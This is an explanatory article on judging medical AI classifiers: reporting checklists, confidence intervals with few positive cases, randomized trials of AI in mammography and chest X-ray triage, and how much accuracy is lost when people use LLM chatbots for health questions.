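The choice of measure matters little if the test itself was unsound. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist from 2024, sets out what a paper on a medical prediction model should report. A companion tool, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, developed through surveys of experts, helps readers judge whether the results are biased. It has 18 questions about the evaluation of a model, including these:

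- Do the participants represent the people for whom the model is intended?
- Did the people who established the true classes do so without knowing the model's inputs?
- Did the developers keep information from the test cases out of the training?
- If they corrected for unequal classes, did they test the model on data without that correction?

The last question is needed because developers often copy rare cases or discard common ones until the classes are equal. Doing this to the training data can help, but it distorts the estimated probabilities, which is why another question covers whether the developers recalibrated the model. Doing it to the test set makes precision look far too high, and a report that gave only balanced accuracy would not reveal the problem.

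PROBAST+AI also asks whether the developers evaluated performance appropriately, and names calibration, discrimination (how well the model ranks cases) and net benefit as examples. These are three of Van Calster and colleagues' four items. Six people, including Van Calster, co-wrote both papers, so the agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

### When positive cases are few

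Suppose that a test set contains 20 positive cases and a classifier finds 18 of them. Its sensitivity in the test is 0.90, but with another 20 cases it could easily have been 0.80 or 1. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20) = 0.90 ± 0.13.

This runs from 0.77 to 1.03, which is impossible at the upper end and too optimistic at the lower end. The formula computes the standard error as if the true sensitivity were 0.90, which is the very thing in doubt. The Wilson interval, one of two that Baygin and colleagues name for proportions, avoids this. It includes every possible true sensitivity p for which the observed 0.90 is within 1.96 standard errors:

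|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 20).

The solutions run from 0.70 to 0.97, so the classifier might miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of positive cases. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson method gives 0.68 to 0.99.

The next table gives the Wilson interval for larger numbers of positive cases, and the size of test set needed to collect them at 1% prevalence:

| Positive cases | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Test set needed at 1% prevalence |
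|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 100,000 |

Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class, and note that researchers can now calculate the number needed for a particular model. Developers can also collect extra positive cases, as long as readers recalculate precision for the real prevalence.

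Accuracy does not reflect this uncertainty. If the test set also has 1,980 negative cases and the specificity is also 0.90, accuracy is 0.90 with a margin of only 1.3 percentage points either way, because there are so many negative cases. Balanced accuracy is also 0.90, but its margin is almost 7 points because half its weight is on sensitivity, which is estimated from only the 20 positive cases.

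Comparisons between classifiers are even less reliable. Suppose a second classifier finds 16 of the same 20 cases, all of which the first also found. The two classifiers differ on only two cases. If they were equally good, each of those cases would be equally likely to favour either one, so both cases would favour the same classifier half the time.

The sample size that matters is the number of independent cases. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a model classifies seven of ten people correctly, an accuracy of 0.70 with a confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.93. Cutting each person's recording into hundreds of segments would produce thousands of test cases, but still only ten independent ones, one per person.

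### A trial of AI in breast screening

Even a large, unbiased test set with a full report can't show what people will do with a classifier's output. The most direct way to find out is a randomized trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of one in Sweden with about 106,000 women.

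In half of the cases, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other half, software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, and radiologists read the images in both.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
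| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because more cancers will appear before the next round if screening misses them. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The result met the trial's aim, which was to show that AI would not raise the rate by 20% or more.

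*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds results from the trial's other publications. Reading workload fell by 44.3% in the interim analysis of about 80,000 women and by 44.2% in the full trial. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. These figures give an accuracy of about 98.4% with AI and 98.3% without it, and a balanced accuracy of about 0.90 and 0.86. Accuracy barely rose even though screening with AI found more cancers, and neither score includes the reduction in workload.

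Roughly two thirds of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from fewer cancers appearing later. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or before the next round. If the rate of cancers found between screenings had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 per 1,000 at screening would alone have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Screening may have caught some of the additional cancers early, while others might never have made the woman ill. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't show how many were of each kind.

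Test results can also fail to hold on new data, even before any doctor sees the output. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a study of Google's mammography software in the UK. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them, at nearly the same specificity. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed resetting.

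The 54.1% doesn't show that Google's software is worse than the Swedish programme, which scored 80.5%. The British study followed women for 39 months, so there was more time for missed cancers to be found, and it tested the software alone. For similar reasons, Van Calster and colleagues warn against comparing models on figures from different populations.

### Software that saved hours in a delay of weeks

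In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested software intended to help diagnose lung cancer earlier by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that the software had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier studies.

The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff at five English hospital trusts. The software was available every day but reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days, so the trial tested the reordering alone.

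| Median time from X-ray | Reordered queue | Usual queue |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but the differences in time to a CT scan and to diagnosis were small enough to be due to chance. Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days. Most of the delay came after the report, and Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to arrange the next steps quickly. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT scan the same day. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

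A better classifier would have made little difference to the result. The software flagged some abnormality on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, or 90%, while radiologists did so for 472, or 85%. The software might have been more useful for prompting a second look at X-rays that it flagged but the radiologist reported as normal. There were such X-rays for 53 of the 558 patients, and their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, compared with 38 when both the software and the radiologist found something. A second look might have shortened that wait, but the trial did not test this. It would also take a lot of work, because the software and the radiologist disagreed about some finding on 30% of all X-rays.

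### People who get less from a model than it knows

In both trials, radiologists remained responsible for reading the images. When people have to question a model and interpret its answers, much more of the model's accuracy can be lost. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked what condition might be involved and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

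Given the full scenario, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people without a chatbot. Both groups of people chose the right kind of care about equally often.

Information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Although the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, users often left it out of their final answer. The chatbots' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Testing with simulated users didn't solve the problem, because they got better results than real users and predicted real users' results only weakly.

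The models in this study, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old. Current models may do much better with the same users, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that they do. Doctors using a model can lose information in the same way. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Using a model can also change its users over time. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. A hospital would notice a loss of skill only if it kept measuring its doctors' unaided work after buying the software.
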